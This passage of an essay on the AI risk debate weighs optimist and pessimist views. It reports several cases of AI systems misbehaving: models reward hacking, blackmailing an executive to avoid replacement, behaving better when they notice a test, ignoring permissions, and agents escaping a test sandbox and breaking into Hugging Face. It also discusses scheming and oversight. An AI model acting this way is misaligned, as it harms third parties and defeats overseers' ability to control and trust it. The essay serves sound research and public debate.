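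The researchers found a simple remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent, presumably because it no longer learned to think of itself as a cheat. Garriga-Alonso takes this as a sign that models know right from wrong, and that what matters is whether they see themselves as bad. That may well be correct, but the remedy came after the problem, and developers would need to recognise each problem of this kind before they could fix it.

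In the best-known experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models control of a fictional company's email (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

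Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have guessed that they were being tested. When asked to consider this possibility, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it concluded it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if it had blackmailed him only because it thought the scenario was fictional. The difference also suggests that good behaviour in tests can be misleading.

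Garriga-Alonso thinks models mostly misbehave when they believe their users want them to. He discusses a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI. In the test, a model trading shares received an illegal tip while its colleagues pressed it for profits. Insider trading fell to almost zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it. This is good evidence for his explanation of the trading case, but the explanation fits the office blackmail test less well. When Lynch and colleagues explicitly told the model not to behave this way, blackmail fell only from 96 percent to 37 percent.

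### What developers have fixed

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, became quite nervous during the first half of 2025. Companies were relying much more heavily on rewards to train models, and several of the resulting models lied or cheated. By January 2026 he was more optimistic than he had ever been. He explained why in *Alignment is not solved*, adding in the subtitle that alignment increasingly looks solvable.

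Anthropic's main evidence comes from *automated auditing*, in which one AI system tries to tempt the model under test into misbehaving and another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved, with GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5. Anthropic dealt with the office scenarios by adding some examples of good behaviour and relevant exercises to its training. Leike says the bad behaviour has been "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

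Leike takes seriously the possibility that models behave better when they recognise a test. For Opus 4.5, his colleagues found that one set of training data had made the model much more likely to notice that it was being tested. They removed the data, and the resulting model noticed less often and also behaved better. He concludes that noticing tests has some effect on the results but explains only a small part of the improvement, at least for Anthropic's models.

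Even a perfect test record puts only a loose limit on how often a model will misbehave. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3 percent (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a model handling a million similar situations would misbehave about 3,000 times. The limit also assumes that the test resembles real use, which is hardest to ensure for rare and extreme situations.

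Leike is optimistic, but he doesn't hold the fine-by-default view. He thinks alignment has gone well because people worked on it, and he considers aligning systems that surpass us an unsolved problem. Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic and believes our present tools will probably be enough. In his profile for a research training programme, he calls alignment solved for models built in the current way and says the remaining danger comes mainly from human conflict and future models that may be different.

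### Have the hard problems arrived yet?

Hubinger accepts most of this good news but denies that it is much evidence about the hard part of alignment. Someone who supervises a less capable system can read what it did and correct it. People can still follow what current models do, but nobody can reliably supervise a system in this way when its work is too complicated to follow.

He thinks the same about the experiments. The misbehaving models were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions, misbehaved openly and took invented scenarios to be real. He expects this to change as models improve. A weak model can play the rogue AI of science fiction and attempt crude blackmail. A more capable one might instead play a superintelligence the way it thinks a real one would act. If that character were misaligned, it would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

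Hubinger is most worried about training models to do tasks like running a business for months, which he thinks companies have barely begun. A model that could do this would be very profitable. The training would reward it for gathering resources and influence, and might turn a loose collection of habits into an agent with consistent long-term goals. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well until training ended and could no longer correct its goals.

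In 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic, and gave a 10 to 15 percent chance to the danger that training would bring out a misaligned character. If we add his original figure for training on text and treat the three as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem is 32 to 43 percent. If we lower only the figure for text, as he has done, the chance falls to 29 to 39 percent. Hubinger doesn't combine the figures himself, but they show why he can agree with the optimists about current models and remain almost as worried as before.

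Garriga-Alonso answers the suggestion that models are too weak to reveal their real aims by pointing out that they write out their reasoning before they act, and aren't yet clever enough to hide a plot there. He thinks that if they were going to want to take over, we should have seen at least some of them considering it. This is evidence against the idea that current models are secretly waiting for their chance. It is less relevant to Hubinger's main worry, that a different kind of training will create aims that today's models don't have.

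Critics often complain that predictions of doom can't be tested. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no theory that data could refute. This criticism doesn't apply to Hubinger, because he says which kind of training should cause the trouble. He wants researchers to try that training on small models, using long tasks, and see what happens before companies do it with large ones.

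### Accidents or plans?

A machine that pursues the wrong goal is more worrying than one that is erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They gave models the same problem many times and separated the errors into *bias*, which is the same each time, and *variance*, which is scattered. They define *incoherence* as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

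Two archers illustrate the idea. One always hits a spot 30 centimetres left of the target, while the other's arrows land all around it. Both are poor shots, but only the first seems to be aiming at something else.

Errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems but often less coherent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

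This counts against the picture of a machine with one fixed purpose, but incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount. If a better model cuts bias from 4 units of error to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, its incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent even though both kinds of error fall. Many of the tests also had correct answers, such as multiple-choice science questions, and a model that answers chemistry questions erratically could still have consistent goals. Failures that resemble industrial accidents could also be large.

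### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. The test environment was supposed to be sealed off, and OpenAI had turned down some of the models' usual safeguards. Agents built on these models got out, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and data sets.

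Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to the technical report it published in August. Kate Klonick (2026) recounts in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that OpenAI initially explained that the models had been trying to cheat on their assigned task.

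METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

Yann LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents, as Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. He thinks the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked and escaped because the test environments were leaky and badly designed. Klonick quotes several security experts who said much the same. She thinks OpenAI made its own carelessness sound like a sign of its models' brilliance, though she allows that people who have warned about AI for years can plausibly claim vindication.

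LeCun explains well how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. If they were only doing what they had been asked, that supports the advocates more than it supports LeCun. Advocates have long predicted that capable agents would take harmful steps in pursuit of ordinary goals, as Russell's robot does when asked to fetch coffee.

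The incident doesn't support every part of the advocates' case, though. As far as METR could tell, the agents were pursuing a test score, not world domination. Nothing suggests they had behaved well for months while they waited for an opportunity. About 500 of the agents did not take part in the attack, but the other 700 worked together towards a common end, which doesn't fit Hägele and colleagues' picture of scattered errors very well.

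Richard Hanania thinks the reaction was too gloomy. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), he asks us to imagine testing cars after removing their seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes. Many crash-test dummies would be damaged, but this wouldn't show that the cars people actually drive are unsafe. He also notes that the dangers of new technologies usually appear early, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, which gives people time to respond.

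The comparison is a fair warning against reading too much into tests without safeguards, but in this case the model got out of the test environment and harmed a third party. Seatbelts also protect us from a driver's mistakes without making him a better driver. If a model behaves safely only because of the safeguards around it, training hasn't made it safe by default, although Hanania can reply that training doesn't need to.

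A second case came from OpenAI's own tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what it had permission to do. This was one of several pauses that followed the summer's incidents. Optimists can rightly say that the tests caught the problem, though advocates can also rightly say that one of the world's most experienced developers still couldn't get its best model to respect limits more than a year after the office experiments. Leike's figures came mostly from Anthropic's models in 2025, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a good reason not to assume that every new model will behave better than the last.

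### Could each generation align the next?

Pope and Belrose expect controllable models to help us control their successors, and they see no reason why this couldn't continue to very high levels of capability. Leike has a more modest version of this hope. He argues that we only need a model that is as good as we are at alignment research and that we can trust to do it, so we don't have to align a superintelligence ourselves. Since this model would be no cleverer than its supervisors, they could still check its work.

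In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. This supports Leike's claim that machines can do useful alignment work when success is measurable. But researchers can only mitigate failures they know about, and Hubinger worries mainly about failures that stay hidden. Leike himself says his team made little progress during 2025 on difficult tasks without a clear measure of success.

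A reader commenting on Leike's post raises another problem, which is that copies of one AI model may all make the same mistakes. Science corrects its mistakes partly because different people make different ones. If five independent reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw in a piece of research, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they could all miss it in as many as one in five cases. Companies could reduce this danger by using models from different developers, but those models learn from much the same text.

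Errors could also build up from one generation to the next. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of aligning its successor, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that the model is still aligned after ten handovers is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). This argument has the same form as LeCun's argument against long answers, and one can likewise reply that an aligned model may notice and correct an earlier mistake. But a misaligned model may not try to correct it, and may be more capable than anyone who does.

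Samin doubts that the process can start at all, because he thinks any system able to work out how to align a superhuman machine would already be superhuman, and we would have to align it first. This seems too strong, because many human-level systems working quickly might solve problems that we haven't had time to solve. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes a better objection. If some laboratories use their human-level systems for alignment research while others use theirs to build more powerful AI, both kinds of work speed up, and the more powerful AI may still arrive before we know how to align it.

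The experiments show that training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and that developers have so far been good at removing it once they have found it. They don't show how a system will behave once people can no longer follow what it does. Someone who expects people to be able to check what AI does for a long time can reasonably find these results encouraging, but anyone who expects that ability to be lost within a few years needs other evidence. One example would be evidence that researchers can recognise a hidden aim from a model's internal activity, tested on models in which they have deliberately planted one.

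## Would ordinary engineering, markets and institutions catch problems in time?

Bad behaviour in a trained model needn't lead to disaster if people notice it and fix it in time. Most technologies became safe this way, and many people who hold the fine-by-default view expect the same of AI.

Yann LeCun compares AI with jet airliners. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he warned that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that this was like demanding, in 1925, a way to control aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the jet engine existed, and that engineers later made them extremely safe through decades of refinement, without any special theory of safety.

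Pinker argues similarly in *Enlightenment Now*. He describes AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop step by step, test before use and keep adjusting. He trusts oversight and accountability to deal with careless makers. He cites Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that stay up, because that is what they mean by building a bridge. Russell offered this as a standard for AI researchers, and he doesn't think they meet it yet.

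The Comet, the first jet airliner, is a good example of how correction works. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded the others, modified them, and put them back into service in March without knowing what had gone wrong. About two weeks later another broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal split. They found that cracks were spreading from the corners of openings in the cabin, and later designers knew how to prevent this.

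Correction worked in aviation because crashes were obvious, each one killed dozens of people rather than millions, and investigators could work out the cause. It also helped that aircraft changed slowly. Suppose engineers need ten months to understand and fix a fault. If aircraft performance doubles every ten years, aircraft will be about 6 percent better by the time the fix is ready. METR's time horizon for AI doubled about every five months between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, AI systems could handle tasks four times as long by the time the fix arrived.

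### Five chances to stop

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a related argument, which they find in Pinker, in Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and in an essay by Blake Richards and co-authors. It grants that a superintelligence might come and might have goals that conflict with ours:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
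3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Pinker's advice about the first checkpoint is "don't build one". Richards and his co-authors stress the next two, arguing that a machine would have reason to keep people alive until it could do without their labour, and that a fully automated economy is still a long way off. Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious users.

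Swoboda and colleagues argue that checkpoints are unlikely to stop a superintelligence once it exists. They say it could earn money in financial markets and hack into a weapons facility. It might also copy itself widely, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage.

This criticism assumes that the machine is very capable. One that was only slightly better than people at hacking and persuasion might fail at several of these steps, and the later checkpoints could then stop it. The checkpoints are therefore most useful against the intermediate systems that defenders of gradual correction expect us to learn from.

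Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to. New abilities have surprised developers, and tools for interpreting a network can produce convincing but false explanations. No leading laboratory paused when the 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is about what people *can* do. Risk advocates agree that people can refuse to build a superintelligence, and many of them are asking people to refuse. To support the fine-by-default view, the argument also needs the premise that people will use their opportunities to refuse without much prompting. It also makes the checkpoints look more distinct than they are likely to be. If the whole economy is automated, it will happen one job at a time, with no single company deciding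 on the overall change.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest defence of gradual correction is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

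The word "normal" has caused some confusion. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Yascha Mounk objects that something on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they only mean we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They also say that an impressive new model shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, and that a disappointing one shouldn't make anyone adopt it, because their argument is about what happens after a model exists.

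*AI as Normal Technology* divides the route from a new idea to its effects on society into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides of the same name.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Reliability lags behind capability |
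| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but Narayanan notes in his slides that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

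Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect this slowness to last. Factory owners gained little from electricity until decades later, after they had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing practice games, while driverless cars, which improve through a similar loop of practice and correction, took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing repeatedly.

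Their best example of caution comes from medicine. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool used whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs, so in testing it was partly "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be slow to trust the next tool.

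### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about safety that is largely separate from their argument about speed. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor favor keeping very capable systems from gaining power. They think people worried about superintelligence have given up on this and so rely entirely on giving the systems good goals.

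Engineers in other fields already know many ways to do this. Under the security principle of *least privilege*, an agent that books travel wouldn't get access to the payroll, because it doesn't need it. Companies can also audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, make its actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable programs watch it. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These methods don't require a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a requirement would either lead the person to approve decisions without checking them or make the system too slow to compete.

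Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has done well at less important work. People who warn of AI catastrophe sometimes imagine a machine that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it consumes the whole world. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what would happen if someone sent a robot like this to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. It might run through traffic or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

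That reply is convincing for a machine that is too literal-minded, but less so for a schemer, which would pass every trial run. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a mere engineering problem, though an important one, and point out that people looking for it can examine the system's internals and use other AI to help. Their guide says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Experiments on today's models don't support that much confidence, since some models learned to evade a lie detector that missed too many lies.

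They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements all but ruled out an impact. A critic could accept the label but conclude that the risk should be investigated promptly, since astronomers resolved the question by observing the asteroid as soon as they knew of the danger. Critics also doubt the comparison, because better measurements can reveal an asteroid's path, while the danger from AI depends on decisions that many companies, governments and users have yet to make.

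### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Policies that would build it include protecting whistleblowers, requiring developers to report accidents, and helping hospitals and software companies adopt AI for defence. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing models' weights.

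They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Nonproliferation would also create single points of failure. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A flaw in one dominant AI model could similarly expose everything built on it.

Most of their proposals would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. The exceptions are measures such as encouraging companies to release open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. People can also favour resilience without thinking the danger is small. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, accepts most of the argument that AI could help someone kill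 thousands or even millions of people, but still thinks a strict nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and bad for freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect existing kinds of policy to be enough if governments carry them out well, so it is somewhat misleading to say that they expect things to go well by default. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they write that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They also complain that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires.

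### Does slow adoption make AI safer?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that people will be slow to use advanced AI and that control is enough without alignment. Many people use AI without waiting for proof that it is reliable. For example, lawyers in New York filed a brief full of cases that AI had invented.

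In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes the view that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose as three claims: AI will automate AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Williams observes that each claim is about both the direction of change and its speed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the direction, so they mostly disagree about the speed.

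For safety, though, it matters whether attackers face the same delays as legitimate users. A hospital that wants to use AI must choose a product, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal who wants to attack the hospital doesn't have to do any of this. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asked whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agreed with them about jobs, since unemployment was below 5 percent and growth was about average, but not about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They reply that their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and never depended on slow adoption. That is fair, but it means we can't learn much about misuse from any amount of evidence that businesses adopt AI slowly.

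AI companies are another exception, because they can use a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for a product or a customer. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and one of the models responsible was unreleased. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting an agent to real computers is deployment in the sense that matters, and that isolating the test better would have prevented the attack. Both points seem right, but on this definition deployment comes so early that the economy's slow adoption of AI offers little protection.

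Self-improving AI is even harder to reconcile with their view. The guide says it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because obstacles in the outside world would remain. By July 2026 one of them, Narayanan, had become more cautious. In his keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

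Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there was no evolutionary pressure for our savanna-dwelling ancestors to be as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes human tools, so better AI will often make people better too. This reply defends the prediction partly by changing what counts as human ability. A forecaster who merely copies the AI's answer will do exactly as well as the AI, but that is no reason to be reassured.

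In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts somewhat against the prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so persuading them to donate is not the same as persuading them to harm themselves.

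### Will customers insist on control?

An AI agent that ignores instructions is of little use to a business, so companies have a commercial reason to make their systems obedient. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main means of keeping people in control of AI. Their main evidence is driverless cars. Waymo has been cautious and is ahead of its rivals. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed, and Uber sold its driverless-car unit, which had been notoriously careless. They think Waymo's safety contributed to its success.

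They also describe industries in which competition made products more dangerous. American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies all saved money by neglecting safety until regulators made them pay for the results. In social media, the harm is hard to trace to any one company, so neither customers nor regulators have done much about it. Everyone can see when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, and whose car it was, but if an AI system secretly copied itself to other computers, its owner might not know.

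Customers are also more willing to pay to avoid harm to themselves than harm to strangers. The law can't fully make up the difference, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only 1 percent of its value, or $10 billion. Even under strict liability, a perfectly rational company would spend no more than $10 billion to remove a risk whose expected damage is a hundred times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a big enough company might take civilisation down with it, and regard that as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

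Markets are therefore good at correcting faults that customers notice and suffer from. Most of today's faults are like this, which may be why ordinary models now behave so much better than they used to.

### Defenders will have AI too

If attackers have powerful AI, so will the people who protect computers and make medicines. Programmers have long had *fuzzers*, tools that bombard software with unexpected input to find its flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor say these tools have been superhuman for years. Anyone could download them, including criminals, yet they mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* extends the argument to biology. AI that can design a deadly virus might also help design vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that works against every such virus.

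The argument is persuasive about software that a well-run company can update overnight, but weaker wherever defence depends on the slow processes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all the time in between. Even if AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have arrived only a few days sooner.

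Slow adoption can therefore favour the attacker. A small hospital may run old software for years after a fix exists, because nobody has the time or money to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the first computer worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Society survived that period without much trouble. Whether it would survive a similar period in which attackers used diseases would depend on how bad the first attack was.

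### Hanson on law

Robin Hanson doubts that machines have to share our values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he observes that people live peacefully with strangers whose values they don't share, because everyone finds the same laws useful. Competitors, customers and courts restrain powerful firms, and Hanson expects them to restrain AI in much the same way. In 2023 he proposed making developers liable for the damage their systems do and requiring them to insure against it.

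He answers the objection that machines would break our laws once they were stronger than we are. Working people could take everything retired people own, but they don't, because the laws that protect pensions also protect workers' property. Machines would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and robbing humans might endanger those laws.

This makes coexistence more plausible than it first appears, but workers respect pensions partly because they expect to grow old, and that reason doesn't carry over to machines, which don't become human. Groups have also kept strict laws among themselves while robbing outsiders, as European settlers did in America. Hanson could reply that humans would be inside the system from the start and would own much of what the machines used. That would help as long as the machines stood to lose a lot by rewriting the rules, which might not be the case if they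 were far more capable than people and could coordinate well.

### When there is only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradual correction fails when we need it most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't repair after launch. Researchers can likewise experiment on weak AI systems, but they have to get alignment right on their first attempt with a system powerful enough to destroy them if they fail. Swoboda and colleagues make the same point about superintelligence, and think it sets AI apart from most other technologies.

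SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, a company that can afford four attempts has about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A company with equally skilled engineers that can afford only one attempt has a 50 percent chance.

People sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Apollo 11 was the first attempt to land people on the Moon, and it brought its crew home safely. NASA managed this by rehearsing almost everything except the landing itself. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. If AI improves gradually, researchers may be able to rehearse in a similar way, by testing systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks failure is certain. But the Apollo programme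 was one of the largest deliberate efforts in history, so its success suggests that special effort can work and doesn't show that ordinary engineering would be enough.

There may also be no single critical moment. If many systems of similar strength exist, one may attempt something terrible and fail, and people would then learn from the attempt. LeCun and Hanson expect this kind of future. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious attempt to succeed, which requires the machine to hide its intentions until it is strong enough.

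Unlike aircraft, some machines have been designed to cheat inspections. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers measured the cars on ordinary roads in 2014, and regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. Ordinary institutions did catch it, but only after about six years, during which Volkswagen sold millions of these cars worldwide. The software wasn't intelligent, and a system that chose for itself when to behave well would presumably be harder to catch.

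### Pauses, promises and an accord

In 2026 AI companies had to deal with several real failures, which makes the year a modest test of these arguments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. People who worry about haste would have predicted this change. When several companies are nearly level, none has a significant lead, so a rule like this would not require any of them to stop.

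However, the companies did stop some of their work in the summer. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, halted outside tests of their hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

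OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. As with the Comet, work had resumed and another failure followed within weeks, but this doesn't show that the two failures had the same cause.

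These pauses count against Swoboda and colleagues' prediction, based on the laboratories' reaction to the 2023 letter, that companies wouldn't act responsibly when more money was at stake. In 2026 far more was at stake, and two leading companies voluntarily stopped valuable work. But each stopped only part of its work, for a few weeks, and mostly after something had gone wrong. Nobody had tested whether either would stop for a year while its rivals kept working.

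Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, evidently doubted that companies' separate decisions would be enough. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is close to the pure fine-by-default view, in which each company's own judgment is enough.

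In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Amber Sinha (2026) argues that talk of superintelligence, whether fearful or utopian, misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking. By Sinha's count, alarm about AI safety has taken over public discussion about once a year since the open letter of 2023. The criticism is fair about some of the language, but in this case the alarm followed damage to a real company.

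On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained in May that the federal government had done nothing concrete about auditing, although both camps supported it. The accord is a start, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. LeCun's comparison with aviation leaves out how much of aviation's safety depends on authorities being able to ground an aircraft whether or not its maker agrees. OpenAI also seems to want something firmer than the accord, since Reuters reported on 9 September that it was calling for mandatory national rules.

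All this could show either that correction works or that special effort is needed, depending partly on what counts as special. Aviation routinely grounds fleets after a crash, but no industry routinely places outside evaluators inside rival companies and coordinates how fast they develop new products. The people proposing this for AI are the ones building the systems. Ordinary methods did find and contain visible, survivable failures, as both sides would have expected, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about failures that are neither visible nor survivable.

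As far as outsiders can tell, AI development has not slowed since October. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, there is also less time to learn from each mistake. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

The most encouraging case for the optimists is GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's own tests caught its disregard for permissions before release, without anyone outside the company having to be hurt first. But by November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was near the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Either OpenAI had solved the problem in about two months or it had decided to accept what remained of it. An outside auditor ought to be able to find out which, but under a voluntary accord no one can force a company to admit an auditor.

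## Who holds each view, and why do experts disagree?

Yann LeCun isn't worried by incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Both men understand these systems very well, so their disagreement can't be due to a lack of technical knowledge. Several researchers have studied why experts disagree.

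### What experts know and what they believe

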